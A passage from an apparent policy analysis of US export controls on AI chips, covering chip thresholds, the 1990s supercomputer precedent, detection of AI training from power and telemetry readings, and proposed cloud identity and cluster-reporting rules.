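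To exempt most gaming cards, BIS also added a test of whether the maker designed or marketed the chip for data centres. The three tests combine like this:

| Type of chip | Full licence | Lighter control | No control under 3A090 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data-centre | TPP of 4,800 or more; or TPP of 1,600 or more with density of 5.92 or more | TPP from 2,400 to 4,800 with density from 1.6 to 5.92; or TPP of 1,600 or more with density from 3.2 to 5.92 | Anything lower |
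| Other | Never | TPP of 4,800 or more | TPP below 4,800 |

Under the lighter control, an exporter shipping to China or another country under a US arms embargo must notify BIS 25 days in advance, and BIS may object. Shipments to most other destinations need no notice.

Designers can't avoid the export controls by dividing a processor into small pieces, because exporters must add up everything on a circuit board. A general-purpose computer is also controlled if it contains even one controlled chip. But BIS does not classify a DNA sequencing machine as a general-purpose computer, even if it contains the same chip. The law therefore already makes some distinctions by use, when the manufacturer has built the chip into a single-purpose machine.

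### Two cards made from one design

NVIDIA sells the same chip design, AD102, to gamers as the RTX 4090 and to data centres as the L40S. Both versions have an area of 608.5 square millimetres, but the L40S has more of its circuits switched on. Without sparsity, a technique the rule disregards, NVIDIA rates the RTX 4090 at 660.6 trillion 8-bit operations per second and the L40S at 733 trillion.

For the RTX 4090:

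TPP = 660.6 × 8 ≈ 5,285, and density = 5,285 ÷ 608.5 ≈ 8.7.

For the L40S:

TPP = 733 × 8 ≈ 5,864, and density = 5,864 ÷ 608.5 ≈ 9.6.

The L40S and the RTX 4090 both score above 4,800, and their scores are only 11 percent apart. Under the 2023 rule, an exporter sending the L40S to China needed a licence, which BIS would normally refuse, while one sending the RTX 4090 only had to give notice. According to CSET, a Baidu subsidiary in Vietnam could buy the RTX 4090 without any licence.

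NVIDIA (2023) told investors that the new rule covered both cards. A week later the government brought forward the start date of the controls on the company's fastest data-centre chips, including the L40S, but not on the gaming card (Export Compliance Daily, *Nvidia Informed New Chip Export Controls 'Effective Immediately'*, 2023).

The L40S has 48 gigabytes of memory, twice as much as the RTX 4090, and its cooling suits a server. But NVIDIA advertises the L40S for graphics and video as well as AI, so even the card under the stricter rules is not purely an AI product.

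BIS knew that this part of the test was weak and asked the public how to define a data-centre chip more precisely. CNAS's *Comments on the Advanced Computing/Supercomputing IFR* (2024), a reply from researchers at a Washington security think tank, called the problem "to some extent intractable". For the lighter control, BIS requires exporters to send a data sheet or similar document, written by the chip's maker, showing how the maker designed and marketed the chip. NVIDIA also forbids data-centre use in the software licence for its gaming cards, but the chip is the same whether or not the customer complies.

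### What each version caught

The table applies the same arithmetic to the best-known chips. Densities use NVIDIA's published chip areas.

| Chip | Market | TPP | Density | 2022 rule | 2023 rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | Data centres | 4,992 | 6.0 | Covered | Full licence |
| A800 | Data centres in China | 4,992 | 6.0 | Not covered | Full licence |
| H100 | Data centres | 15,800 | 19.4 | Covered | Full licence |
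| H800 | Data centres in China | 15,800 | 19.4 | Not covered | Full licence |
| L40S | Data centres | 5,864 | 9.6 | Not covered | Full licence |
| RTX 4090 | Gaming | 5,285 | 8.7 | Not covered | Notification |
| RTX 4090 D | Gaming in China | 4,707 | 7.7 | Not yet on sale | Not covered |
| H20 | Data centres in China | 2,368 | 2.9 | Not yet on sale | Not covered |

The 2022 rule covered only chips with fast connections, which exempted gaming cards but also made the rule easy to evade. The 2023 rule closed that gap but covered graphics products too. NVIDIA responded with the last two chips in the table. The RTX 4090 D is an RTX 4090 with about a tenth of its processing cores switched off, which brings its TPP just below 4,800. The H20's TPP is 32 points below 2,400, and its density is below 3.2 because it keeps most of the H100's area but has much less arithmetic capacity. It also kept very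 fast memory, which matters more than arithmetic when a finished model is answering questions. In April 2025 the government told NVIDIA that the H20 needed a licence because of its memory and connection speeds.

BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (January 2026) allows case-by-case review of sales to China for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and total memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. It names NVIDIA's H200 and AMD's MI325X as examples. The MI325X was already on sale and falls just under both limits, with a TPP of about 20,900 and a bandwidth of 6,000 gigabytes a second. The limits reflect a decision about which generation of chips to sell, since nothing in the technology changes at a TPP of 21,000.

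The 2026 rule also requires an independent American laboratory to test samples from each shipment. The laboratory can measure a chip's speed, but the factory that makes the chip has a harder job because it often has only the customer's design file. CSET says factories have no technology for screening these files for TPP and density. In 2023 BIS told factories to investigate orders from companies based in China and similar countries for chips with more than 50 billion transistors and high-bandwidth memory. The memory requirement excludes laptop processors such as Apple's M3 Max, which has 92 billion transistors, more than the H100's 80 billion.

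A 2025 rule from the US Bureau of Industry and Security requires factories to presume that an advanced logic chip is a controlled data-centre chip unless the evidence shows otherwise. Morrison Foerster reports that the bureau's November 2026 rule made this presumption harder for some designers to overcome. The presumption means that officials do not have to recognise every AI chip, but makers of other advanced chips have to prove that theirs are not controlled data-centre chips.

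Ordinary central processors can also fall under 3A090. This is a realistic possibility because some server processors now include circuits for multiplying tables of numbers. CSET's *A Growing Yard* says that a processor exceeding the thresholds would need a licence, regardless of what BIS intended. Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Should Clarify Whether Chip Controls Apply to AI-Capable CPUs, Researchers Say* (2024) reports the researchers' request for clarification.

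Chip companies say that the controls already cover ordinary products. The Semiconductor Industry Association objected that a January 2025 rule, which would have extended licensing worldwide, applied to mainstream products, including consumer products, "regardless of use case or cluster size" (SIA 2025). The US-China Business Council, which represents American companies trading with China, believes that recent rules have covered consumer technology by mistake and asked for thresholds that rise as chips improve (USCBC 2025). Both groups represent sellers, but NVIDIA's top gaming card of 2025, the RTX 5090, does exceed the 4,800 limit, with a TPP of about 6,700. The next model down is below it, at about 3,600. If the limit does not change, less expensive gaming cards will eventually reach it.

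### The precedent of supercomputer controls

The United States had the same difficulty with supercomputers in the 1990s. Its export rules measured a computer's speed in MTOPS, or millions of theoretical operations per second. From January 1996, civilian customers in about 50 countries, including China, Russia, India and Israel, needed a licence for any computer above 7,000 MTOPS. The threshold for military customers was 2,000 MTOPS.

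The thresholds kept changing. GAO's *Export Controls* (2000), a report by Congress's auditor, counted five revisions between 1993 and August 2000, when the limit for these countries rose to 28,000. In January 2002 the president raised it from 85,000 to 190,000, according to GAO's *Export Controls* (2002). The limit had grown 27-fold in six years, from 7,000 to 190,000, doubling about every 15 months.

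Officials justified the last increase partly by predicting that servers with 32 of Intel's Itanium processors would soon be widely available. IT World Canada's *GAO* reports that the auditor found the increase inadequately justified. In *Two thoughts on the Future of AI Regulation, Part 2*, Muffett recalls governments classing games consoles as supercomputers and expects similar limits on home computing to return.

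The 1996 thresholds drew on *Building on the Basics*, a 1995 Stanford study by Seymour Goodman, Peter Wolcott and Grey Burkhart, which examined when a government could realistically control a computer. A machine is controllable if it is large and expensive, few exist, and the maker sells it directly and has to keep servicing it, but not if it is small, cheap and sold by thousands of dealers. Goodman and Wolcott argued that controls make sense only for computers that are both controllable and powerful enough to matter for national security. The lowest speed worth controlling has to rise as ordinary computers improve.

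GAO initially criticized the study in *Export Controls* (1998) for lacking evidence that the computers in question were uncontrollable. In testimony that year, GAO added that countries such as China and Russia could not freely buy machines above 2,000 MTOPS from foreign suppliers. This was a fair criticism of a claim about individual machines, but by 2000 buyers no longer needed a single fast machine.

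Buyers who could not get fast computers under export controls could link slower ones. Engineers had used readily available parts to build clusters that reached about 70,000 MTOPS (millions of theoretical operations per second), two and a half times the new limit, and GAO therefore called the control system "ineffective". Its report included photographs of clusters at Clemson University in South Carolina and a research centre in India. A Lawrence Livermore analysis warned that ignoring clusters created "a false sense of security". The Commerce Department's advisers examined three replacements for MTOPS, but none would have solved the problem. The Congressional Research Service's *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* counted a cluster of personal computers as a high-performance computer.

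Officials at Los Alamos cautioned that a cluster was harder to run than to build. Without a supplier's software, its owners had to schedule hundreds of jobs and move the data by hand.

The government later replaced MTOPS with adjusted peak performance, a measure based on 64-bit arithmetic. The limit under this measure also rose, from 0.75 in 2006 to 70 by 2023. It still applies to whole computers, alongside the TPP limits on AI chips.

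The history of MTOPS counts heavily against any fixed limit on a single chip. An H100 fits in a suitcase and resellers handle large numbers of them, so it is barely controllable by Goodman and Wolcott's criteria. CNAS researchers estimated in 2023 that people linked to China might be able to smuggle thousands to tens of thousands of controlled chips a year by 2025. A cluster of 100,000 chips is easier to control because it is enormous, rare and dependent on its suppliers.

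Controls on AI chips are more workable for frontier training, where gaming cards are poor substitutes. An RTX 4090 exchanges data with other chips at about 64 gigabytes a second, compared with 900 for an H100. CNAS estimates that a cutting-edge general model needs thousands to tens of thousands of controlled chips. Specialised models for tasks such as predicting protein sequences or steering robots need only tens to hundreds, and developers can train them fairly cheaply on gaming cards, so the controls already fail for those models.

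BIS now partly accounts for clusters. Its 2026 rule on data centres that serve Chinese companies adds up the TPP of all the chips involved and applies when the total exceeds 12 million, equivalent to about 760 H100s.

### Chips that are getting worse at science

Since the MTOPS era, AI chips have diverged from other computers in the kind of arithmetic they are designed for. Designers have lately spent nearly all their effort on the low-precision arithmetic that suits neural networks, and little on the 64-bit arithmetic that many simulations need to stop small errors from accumulating. The table gives peak speeds in teraFLOPS, without sparsity, from NVIDIA's specifications.

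| Chip | Announced | 16-bit | 64-bit | 16-bit speed ÷ 64-bit speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V100 | 2017 | 125 | 7.8 | 16 |
| A100 | 2020 | 312 | 19.5 | 16 |
| H100 | 2022 | 989 | 67 | 15 |
| B200 | 2024 | 2,250 | 37 | 61 |
| B300 | 2025 | 2,250 | about 1.3 | about 1,700 |

Through 2022, each new AI chip was faster at both AI work and the 64-bit arithmetic used in science. Then 64-bit speed fell, almost to nothing on the B300. A laboratory that needs 64-bit arithmetic would do better with a five-year-old A100. If this continues, a licence requirement for the newest AI chips will barely affect some physicists, because they would not have chosen those chips.

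Specialisation makes it easier to identify chips that are good only at AI, but some chips are good at both AI and scientific computing. El Capitan, the weapons-simulation computer at Livermore, uses AMD's MI300A. At 16 bits this chip performs about 981 teraFLOPS, which gives it a TPP of about 15,700, nearly the same as the H100's. At 64 bits it performs about 123 teraFLOPS, nearly twice as fast as the H100. A regulator therefore can't use TPP to distinguish a chip in a leading scientific machine from a chip for language models. A regulator could exempt chips with strong 64-bit arithmetic, but this would exempt the MI300A, which would still train language models well, and designers could add 64-bit circuits to an AI chip to qualify.

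Programmers can also get accurate results from imprecise hardware. They split each long number into short pieces, multiply the pieces on the fast circuits and add up the results, much as in long multiplication. One 64-bit multiplication then takes dozens of short ones, which is worthwhile when the short ones run hundreds of times faster. NVIDIA says its Rubin chip reaches about 200 teraFLOPS of 64-bit matrix arithmetic this way, compared with 33 without it. The method suits work that is mostly multiplying large tables of numbers, and helps much less with other calculations.

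Much scientific computing does not need 64-bit arithmetic. Amber, the chemistry program in the Canadian test, does most of its arithmetic at 32 bits, and comparing DNA sequences uses whole numbers. Google designed its TPU for neural networks, and the chip cannot draw graphics, but it has also run simulations of fluids.

### The same chips at other work

In September 2026 Stephen Weis of Anthropic factored an 896-bit RSA number, a product of two large primes from a public code-breaking challenge. He used Claude to adapt existing open-source programs to GPUs and ran them on otherwise idle machines. The computation itself was number theory. It involved searching for enormous quantities of whole numbers with suitable factors, then solving a huge system of equations, and neither step trains or runs a neural network. A reader of Muffett's post also remembers a cluster of PlayStation 3 game consoles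 in Lausanne doing "very heavy duty computational number theory".

The example proves that AI chips remain programmable, but it doesn't show that many people use them for other work, and figures on that are scarce. NVIDIA told investors in a 2022 call (*NVDA 3Q23 transcript*) that it powered 72 percent of the world's 500 fastest supercomputers. That would be about 360 machines, far more than had accelerator chips of any make, so the count must include computers that used only NVIDIA's networking. The most energy-efficient machine on the list, at the Flatiron Institute, a centre for computational science in New York, did run on H100s. NVIDIA had also designed commercial systems around the L40, a chip closely related to the L40S, to simulate three-dimensional virtual worlds, and it named Lockheed Martin and Jaguar Land Rover among the first customers.

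El Capitan, Frontier and Aurora, the first three US machines to exceed 10¹⁸ 64-bit operations per second, hold roughly 145,000 accelerators between them. A single large AI cluster can now hold more than that. Scientific computing therefore uses many of these chips, but probably a small share of the total. Nobody publishes the share, and NVIDIA reports data-centre sales without separating AI from other work.

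BIS intends some of the overlap. In its October 2023 rule, it cites China's use of supercomputers to design nuclear weapons and hypersonic missiles, as well as AI, as reasons for the controls, so it has no reason to exempt simulation. BIS did worry that its definition of a supercomputer might be too broad, and asked whether it would increasingly cover commercial data centres. The threshold is 100 petaFLOPS of 64-bit arithmetic within 41,600 cubic feet, which about 1,500 H100s can reach, regardless of what they are used for.

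### What would settle the point

CSET has checked more than 900 chips against the American rule. Researchers could use such a list to test any proposed definition of an AI chip. They would publish the definition, count the chips it misclassified, and repeat the count two years later with the chips released since. The second count is essential because the 2022 definition looked reasonable until the A800 appeared. A combination of high-bandwidth memory, fast connections and weak 64-bit arithmetic might identify AI chips better than TPP and density, since a designer who removed the first two would make the chip worse at frontier training.

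Evidence about how chips are used would have to come from other sources, such as licence applications, which state what the buyer intends to do with the chips, and the records of public computing centres, which list the field of each project. If the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) published the proportion of controlled chips that applicants wanted for chemistry, graphics or engineering, critics and defenders of the controls could base their arguments on that figure. If it were 1 percent, officials could easily review those buyers individually, but at 20 percent they would be running a licensing system for scientific and industrial computing, even if every chip on the list was also an excellent AI chip.

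## Can AI work be told apart from other work on the same machines?

Training a language model and simulating a protein may draw power differently, even on identical chips. *Workload classification* means inferring what kind of job a machine is running from outward signs such as power draw, without reading its data. If it works, a rule could cover a language model on 100,000 chips and exempt a climate model on the same number, which a rule based only on chip design or cluster size could not do.

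### What a machine shows while it works

Cloud companies already collect many of these signs. They track chips and hours for billing, and monitor power use and traffic between servers to keep their clusters running. Some also measure how busy each chip's processing cores and memory are. Six providers told Heim and colleagues that they often use such figures to understand customers' jobs and improve the service. Heim and colleagues expected frontier training to stand out because it keeps tens of thousands of chips working at a fairly constant rate, moves data between them in regular patterns, and exchanges little data with the internet.

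Training also has a recognisable physical pattern because it repeats the same three stages for each batch of examples. In the forward pass, the model makes predictions. In the backward pass, the software works out how each parameter contributed to the errors, which takes about twice as much arithmetic as the forward pass. It then updates the parameters. Inference needs only forward passes, so it takes about a third as much arithmetic per token as training.

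When training updates the model's weights, the chip mostly moves numbers in and out of memory, so its arithmetic circuits have less to do and its current briefly dips. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (Gargiulo and Kulp, 2026) found that this update distinguishes training from other work more than any other feature does. On a large cluster, a slower cycle should appear in the whole building's power draw, because thousands of chips calculate together, then draw less power while they exchange results. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) models this cycle as repeating about once a second, with power falling by about 30 percent during the exchange.

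A classifier that looks for AI training has to track how a machine's readings change over time, because neither total energy use nor the ratio of arithmetic to data moved is enough to identify it. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, call energy a fundamental constraint, since training uses about three times as much as inference for the same number of tokens. But a power meter doesn't measure tokens, and a chatbot that reads three million tokens uses roughly as much energy as a training run on one million. Rahman and Tajdari also tried 286 non-training set-ups on an H100 and compared how much arithmetic each did per byte moved. About a third (101) fell within the range typical of training.

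### The 95 percent figure

Much of the early optimism about workload classification came from a collection of job records at MIT. In *The MIT Supercloud Workload Classification Challenge* (2022), Tang, Chen and colleagues published readings from 3,430 labelled jobs and invited other researchers to identify them. Their best classifier was a random forest, which takes a vote among many decision trees. It chose correctly among 26 types of neural network up to 93 percent of the time. *An Evaluation of Low Overhead Time Series Preprocessing Techniques* (2022) raised the figure above 95 percent.

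Heim and colleagues cited that result as evidence that cloud providers could classify their customers' jobs. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, described it as 95 percent accuracy in identifying AI training. But every labelled job in the MIT collection trained a neural network, so the classifiers learned to tell one kind of network from another and never had to recognise a simulation or a chatbot. Heim and colleagues did warn that researchers had run most of the jobs themselves under unusually tidy conditions, and that even a 5 percent error rate might be too high if an error meant reporting an innocent customer to a regulator.

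### Two tests in 2026

Gargiulo and Kulp tested the distinction that matters for policy. They clamped a sensor around the power cables of one NVIDIA H200 and sampled the current about ten million times a second for five seconds at a time. They ran 17 language models with 4 billion to 21 billion parameters, recording each one during inference and during three kinds of training. They also recorded 25 non-AI jobs, counting an idle chip as one. With ten recordings of each, that made

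17 × 4 × 10 + 25 × 10 = 930 recordings.

The classifier first decides whether a recording shows AI work and, if it does, whether the work is training. It relies on timing and frequencies and ignores the overall strength of the current. On models it had not seen, it classified 97 percent of recordings correctly, compared with 55 percent for always guessing "training". Accuracy was still about 95 percent at 38,000 samples a second, so expensive equipment may not be necessary.

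However, the non-AI jobs were simpler than real ones. Most were single operations, such as sorting a list, copying memory or multiplying two tables of numbers, while a working simulation combines many of these. The inference recordings covered only the reading of a prompt, not the writing of an answer.

Rahman and Tajdari used more varied jobs and no outside sensor. They collected nine readings that NVIDIA's chips report about themselves, including power, temperature, memory use and clock speed, once a second on nine GPU models, from a laptop chip to the B200. Of their 1,404 runs, 867 were training, 352 were inference and 185 were other work, such as rendering, video processing, cryptocurrency mining and scientific calculations. From 30 seconds of readings, the classifier correctly identified whether a chip was training 98.2 percent of the time. It caught 98.9 percent of the training (its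 recall) and wrongly flagged 3.06 percent of everything else (its false-positive rate). Both studies found that deliberately disguising the work lowers accuracy.

The classifier worked well on unfamiliar chips if it was trained on enough others. When trained on eight of the nine GPU models, it was at least 99.4 percent accurate on the ninth. A classifier trained on only one data-centre chip was still more than 90 percent accurate on other data-centre chips, but one trained on only a gaming or laptop chip was often less than 50 percent accurate on them. A regulator could avoid this problem by collecting examples from many chips. Both studies used only NVIDIA hardware, so neither shows whether the results would carry over to Google's TPUs or to chips from AMD and Huawei.

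### Why most flags could be wrong

When Rahman and Tajdari's classifier flagged something as training, it was right 97.4 percent of the time. It would be right much less often on most real clusters, because about 62 percent of the runs in the test were training. Suppose, purely as an illustration, that a cloud company runs 100,000 jobs, that 1 percent of them are training, and that the classifier performs exactly as it did in the test:

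correct flags = 1,000 × 0.989 = 989

false flags = 99,000 × 0.0306 ≈ 3,029

If only one job in 100 were a training job, three in four of the classifier's flags would be wrong. Its error rates would be unchanged, but there would be 99 other jobs it could wrongly flag for every training job it could catch.

The assumption of 1 percent is plausible. *Characterization of Large Language Model Development in the Datacenter* (2024) reports that pretraining made up 0.9 percent of jobs on one cluster and 3.2 percent on another, even though both clusters served language-model developers. At 3.2 percent, nearly half the flags would still be wrong.

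The few pretraining jobs in those records used 69.5 percent of the GPU time on the first cluster and 94.0 percent on the second. *SAKURAONE* (2026), a study of another language-model cluster, found that jobs on 17 or more servers were 3.3 percent of all jobs but used 73.3 percent of the GPU time. A company interested only in frontier training can therefore ignore small jobs, as Heim and colleagues recommend, and wrongly flag fewer jobs. If 3,300 of the 100,000 jobs in the example were large, including all 1,000 training jobs, the classifier would examine only 2,300 other jobs and wrongly flag about 70 of them. More than nine in ten flagged jobs would then be training jobs.

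Most of that improvement comes from the bill, which already shows how many chips a job used. If the chips a customer rented could not have performed 10²⁶ operations in the rental period, the bill alone is enough to rule out a completed training run above that threshold on them. The classifier is useful only for the remaining large jobs, where it has to distinguish training from large simulations and heavily used chatbots.

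### What more readings would repair

A company could also take several readings before it acted. How much this helps depends on why the classifier makes mistakes.

If the mistakes are random, repetition works very well, provided that the company waits for the readings to agree. An hour-long job gives 120 readings of 30 seconds each. A company that investigated after any single flag would end up investigating nearly every honest customer, since

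1 − (1 − 0.0306)¹²⁰ ≈ 98 percent.

But if it took three readings of each job and investigated only when the classifier flagged all three, it would catch 967 of the 1,000 training jobs and wrongly accuse about three customers out of 99,000. Kimpson and colleagues used a more elaborate version of this idea on simulated power readings from a whole data centre. Their detector had a false-alarm rate of 1 percent per five-minute reading, or about three false alarms a day. By combining a day's evidence before raising an alarm, they reduced this to three false alarms in 2,000 simulated days with no large training run.

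Taking more recordings does not help if a job looks like training every time. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) tested two classifiers published by Gargiulo and Kulp. The one they had strengthened against disguise labelled every recording of undisguised prompt reading as training, while the other mislabelled 2.4 percent of them. Gargiulo and Kulp had included prompt reading among their examples of inference, so the error probably came from differences in the set-up. Kimpson's model was much smaller, with 168 million parameters, and the equipment sampled the current more slowly. A regulator could have the same problem whenever a customer's model or a site's equipment differed from the classifier's examples.

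Scientific simulation is a more serious worry. Like training, many large simulations alternate between heavy computation and communication. Every chip calculates one step of simulated time, exchanges results with neighbouring chips, and starts again. Kimpson and colleagues acknowledge that their detector recognises a regular schedule, not training itself, and that other programs with a similar cycle would set it off. They mention large batches of inference as another possible source of false alarms. No study described here has recorded a climate model running on thousands of chips, although a rule based on cluster size would cover such a job by mistake.

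Rahman and Tajdari tested machines with at most eight GPUs, and the other two sets of measurements came from a single chip. They expect larger clusters to be easier to classify, because chips that train together have to exchange a lot of data, and they detected at least 99.6 percent of training on several GPUs. That expectation is reasonable for telling training from inference, but less reassuring for telling training from simulation, because chips running a simulation also exchange a lot of data.

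Reinforcement learning could blur the boundary between training and inference, because the model generates many answers, which is inference, before it updates its parameters. Neither Gargiulo and Kulp nor Rahman and Tajdari include reinforcement learning among their training jobs, though frontier developers now rely on it heavily.

### Asking customers to declare their work

Kimpson's own method addresses an easier question, which is whether a machine is doing only the work its operator declared. The inspector records what that work looks like on the same machine, and the monitor raises an alarm when it detects anything else. The method does not need examples of forbidden work, and it will not mistake declared prompt reading for training. In a trial on one H200, the monitor caught all 188 episodes of undeclared training on the test day, typically within three seconds. It raised one false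 alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

Even that rate could be too high for a large cluster. If 10,000 chips each had a monitor that raised one false alarm every 8.8 hours, inspectors would receive more than 1,100 an hour. A single alarm is too little evidence to estimate the rate reliably. Inspectors could also wait until many chips raised the alarm together, as chips sharing a training run should. Nobody has yet tried this on a cluster.

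The method also treats all undeclared work alike. When Kimpson ran undeclared non-AI programs, the monitor was in alarm 99.8 percent of the time. The alarms were correct, because an alarm means only that the chip is doing something its operator did not declare. Kimpson compares it to an anomaly under nuclear safeguards, which leads to questions and perhaps a visit but does not prove a violation. This could work for a company that runs the same few AI models all year. But on a public cloud, a scheme meant to single out AI training would also require a declaration and a sample recording from every other user of the monitored machines, including chemists and animators.

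### Who has to be trusted

A classifier is only as reliable as the readings it uses. A cloud company controls its machines, so it can take the readings itself when it checks a customer. The regulator then has to trust the company, which is reasonable only if the company has no stake in the customer's project.

If the suspect owns the chips, the built-in readings come from software the suspect controls. Rahman and Tajdari say their results would then hold only if the hardware also provided sensor access that the owner cannot tamper with, a digital signature on each reading, and a check that the monitoring program is genuine. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) sorts these cases by whether an inspector can trust both the host computer and the GPU, only the host, or neither. If the inspector can trust neither, no reading is guaranteed to be true. Ansari therefore rates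 workload classification as ready for use today only where operators cooperate.

An inspector who uses an outside sensor doesn't have to rely on the owner's software, and the owner cannot change what the sensor measures without changing what the chip does. But someone has to attach a probe to each chip and protect it from interference, and Gargiulo and Kulp think staff would probably have to stay on site. That might suit a treaty between rival governments that covers a few very large sites, but it would be a very heavy burden for an ordinary cloud company whose tenants change by the hour.

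One meter on the cable that supplies the building would be far simpler. Kimpson and colleagues calculate that it would need to take at least two readings a second, which ordinary equipment can easily do. In their simulations, it detected at least 96 percent of undisguised training runs from five minutes of readings, with a false-alarm rate of 1 percent. An ordinary electricity bill would not be enough, because the size of the load does not identify AI. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) points out that 10,000 H100s draw about 10 megawatts, which makes them hard to distinguish from other large users of electricity. In a building with hundreds of tenants, a fast meter could suggest that somebody was training a large model, but the provider would still have to find out who.

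### Training is not the same as danger

A perfect classifier would show that a job was training and perhaps how large it was, but not whether the finished model could help someone make a weapon, because the forward pass, backward pass and update follow the same sequence whatever the model is learning. It might not even show that anyone had made a model. Kimpson's monitor detected a test run that calculated every update and then discarded it as reliably as it detected real training.

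Harmful inference is even harder to recognise. A model that writes a fraudulent email does the same kind of arithmetic as one that writes an honest email of the same length, on the same chip and at the same power. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues, 2025) lists as open questions whether the data that providers hold could reveal malicious cyber activity in an inference job, and whether it could reveal that a training run exceeds a compute threshold. The second question is more promising because it concerns a quantity. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) uses power readings to set an upper limit on how much hidden computation of any type could have occurred.

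An inspector has to see a model's code, training data or behaviour to learn what it is for. Heim and colleagues hope that confidential computing will eventually let a customer prove one fact, such as which data set it used, while keeping everything else secret. Physical signals can sometimes reveal more than the type of job. Gargiulo and Kulp cite attacks that recovered the design of a neural network and even a user's text. A regulator who used such techniques would be reading private work, which workload classification is supposed to avoid.

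Classification could therefore support a rule about large training runs, but not one about dangerous runs. Someone would still have to decide which large runs deserved attention, probably by testing the models or questioning the developers.

### How large a test would have to be

A convincing test would take place on a working cluster with thousands of chips and a normal mix of customers. Kimpson and colleagues plan to measure real training on several GPUs with an outside meter, but do not yet have the equipment. A national supercomputing centre would suit the larger test because it already knows what its users run, and many of their jobs are simulations. The researchers would fix the classifier in advance, apply it to jobs it had never seen, and count mistakes per job rather than per reading.

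The example of 100,000 jobs gives an idea of how good the classifier would have to be. For nine flags in ten to be right when 1 percent of jobs are training, the false-positive rate could be no higher than

(989 ÷ 9) ÷ 99,000 ≈ 0.11 percent,

less than a twenty-seventh of the rate that Rahman and Tajdari measured. They report no errors at all on new, undisguised jobs when the classifier had already learned from the same kinds of chip. But they had only 537 runs of inference and other non-training work. By a standard statistical rule, if a test of *n* independent cases produces no errors, the true error rate could still be as high as about 3 ÷ *n*. For 537 runs that is about 0.6 percent, or some 550 false flags in the example. Showing that the rate was below 0.11 percent would take about 2,700 honest jobs without a single false flag. They would have to be different jobs, too, whereas the 537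 runs came from fewer than 60 programs.

If the company looked only at large jobs, the classifier would not need to be as accurate, but the test would then need hundreds of large simulations, which are expensive and rare. The most useful number researchers could publish is the false-positive rate for these simulations, meaning how often the classifier mistakes them for AI training. If it were close to zero, a regulator could exempt a national laboratory's climate model based on its power readings. If it were high, the laboratory would have to declare its work and let an inspector check it.

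## Can cloud rules be confined to frontier AI?

A cloud company that rents chips to thousands of customers cannot inspect all their work, so a law that relies on cloud companies has to specify which customers to check. Since 2023, American officials have tried to select them by the size of the machine, the size of the training run, the customer's nationality and the location of its parent company. The narrowest of these rules set very high size thresholds, and none of them is in force.

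### The 2023 executive order

President Biden's October 2023 order on AI required anyone who owned or acquired a very large computing cluster to report its location and computing power to the Commerce Department. The threshold was 10²⁰ operations per second in one data centre, with machines connected at more than 100 gigabits per second. The requirement applied whatever the cluster was running, so on paper it covered weather centres as well as AI companies.

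In practice, hardly any scientific machine would have been large enough. El Capitan, the weapons-simulation computer at Livermore, has about 44,500 MI300A chips. At 16 bits its peak speed is

44,500 × 981 × 10¹² ≈ 4.4 × 10¹⁹ operations per second,

less than half the threshold. The order did not specify a precision, but even at 8 bits, where the chips are twice as fast, El Capitan would have stayed just below it. An owner above the threshold only had to file a report.

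The order also told the department to write rules for cloud providers. A provider would have to notify the government when a foreign customer trained a large model that could help with cyberattacks. Until the department wrote a better definition, that meant a training run of more than 10²⁶ operations on a cluster above the 10²⁰ threshold. This requirement would not apply to foreign customers who used the cloud for chemistry or animation. But another provision, which had no computing threshold, would require providers to ensure that their foreign resellers verified the identity of every foreign person who opened an account, even for one small server.

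President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025. By then the department had proposed regulations for both clusters and cloud providers but finalized neither.

### Identity checks on nearly every cloud account

The proposal for cloud providers, published in January 2024, also carried out an older order. In January 2021, on the last full day of his first term, Trump had ordered identity checks on foreign customers of American cloud companies. That order addressed hacking rather than AI training. Hackers were renting servers in the United States, using them for attacks, and disappearing before investigators could trace them.

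The 2021 order defined infrastructure as a service broadly, as any product, including a free trial, that provides processing, storage, networks or similar resources on which customers can run software of their choice. The department read the definition to include proxy services and content delivery networks, which store copies of web pages near the people who read them.

The proposal would have required each provider to have a written programme for identifying customers and recording details such as names, addresses, means of payment and internet addresses. Providers would have had to verify only foreign customers, but to find out who was foreign they would have had to ask every customer, including a bakery in Ohio renting a server for its website. For frontier AI, the proposal would also have required providers to report a foreign customer's large training run within 15 days.

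The proposal therefore combined a very narrow duty with a very broad one. This fits poorly with the critics' prediction that controls on AI will spread to the rest of computing, because the general rule came first and officials added AI to it. But it doesn't help the case for separation either, because officials who want cloud companies to watch for frontier training will find it convenient to use identity checks designed for everybody.

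Cloud companies objected to the cost and the loss of privacy, and doubted that the checks would stop serious attackers, who can use stolen identities. *Updated U.S. Export Controls on Advanced Chips Seek to Close Loopholes* (2024), a memorandum from the consultancy The Asia Group, still described the rule that December as a proposal, which the department might update by the end of the year. There is no sign that the department has completed it since. Revoking Biden's order removed the basis for the reports on training, but the identity checks are based on the 2021 order, so the department could finish that part of the rule without mentioning AI.

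### California's duties on cluster operators

SB 1047, the California bill that the governor vetoed in September 2024, used the same cluster threshold of 10²⁰ operations per second and would have applied its cloud duties only to large customers. Whenever a customer used enough computing power to train a model covered by the bill, the cluster's operator would have had to record who the customer was, how they were paying and what they were doing, and assess whether they intended to train such a model. The operator would also have had to keep the records for seven years and be able to shut down any models the customer was training or running.

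A climate laboratory that rented enough computing power for 10²⁶ operations would have had to identify itself and explain its work. It would then have faced little risk of being shut down, because the shutdown duty concerned AI models. This arrangement is quite close to what Heim and colleagues recommend.

However, the drafting was flawed because the bill did not say how long the customer was supposed to take. Three hundred H100s are "sufficient" to perform 10²⁶ operations if they run at peak speed for nearly 11 years. An operator would presumably have judged by the length of the rental, but a cautious one might have questioned much smaller customers.

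### Volume limits and model weights in the Diffusion Rule

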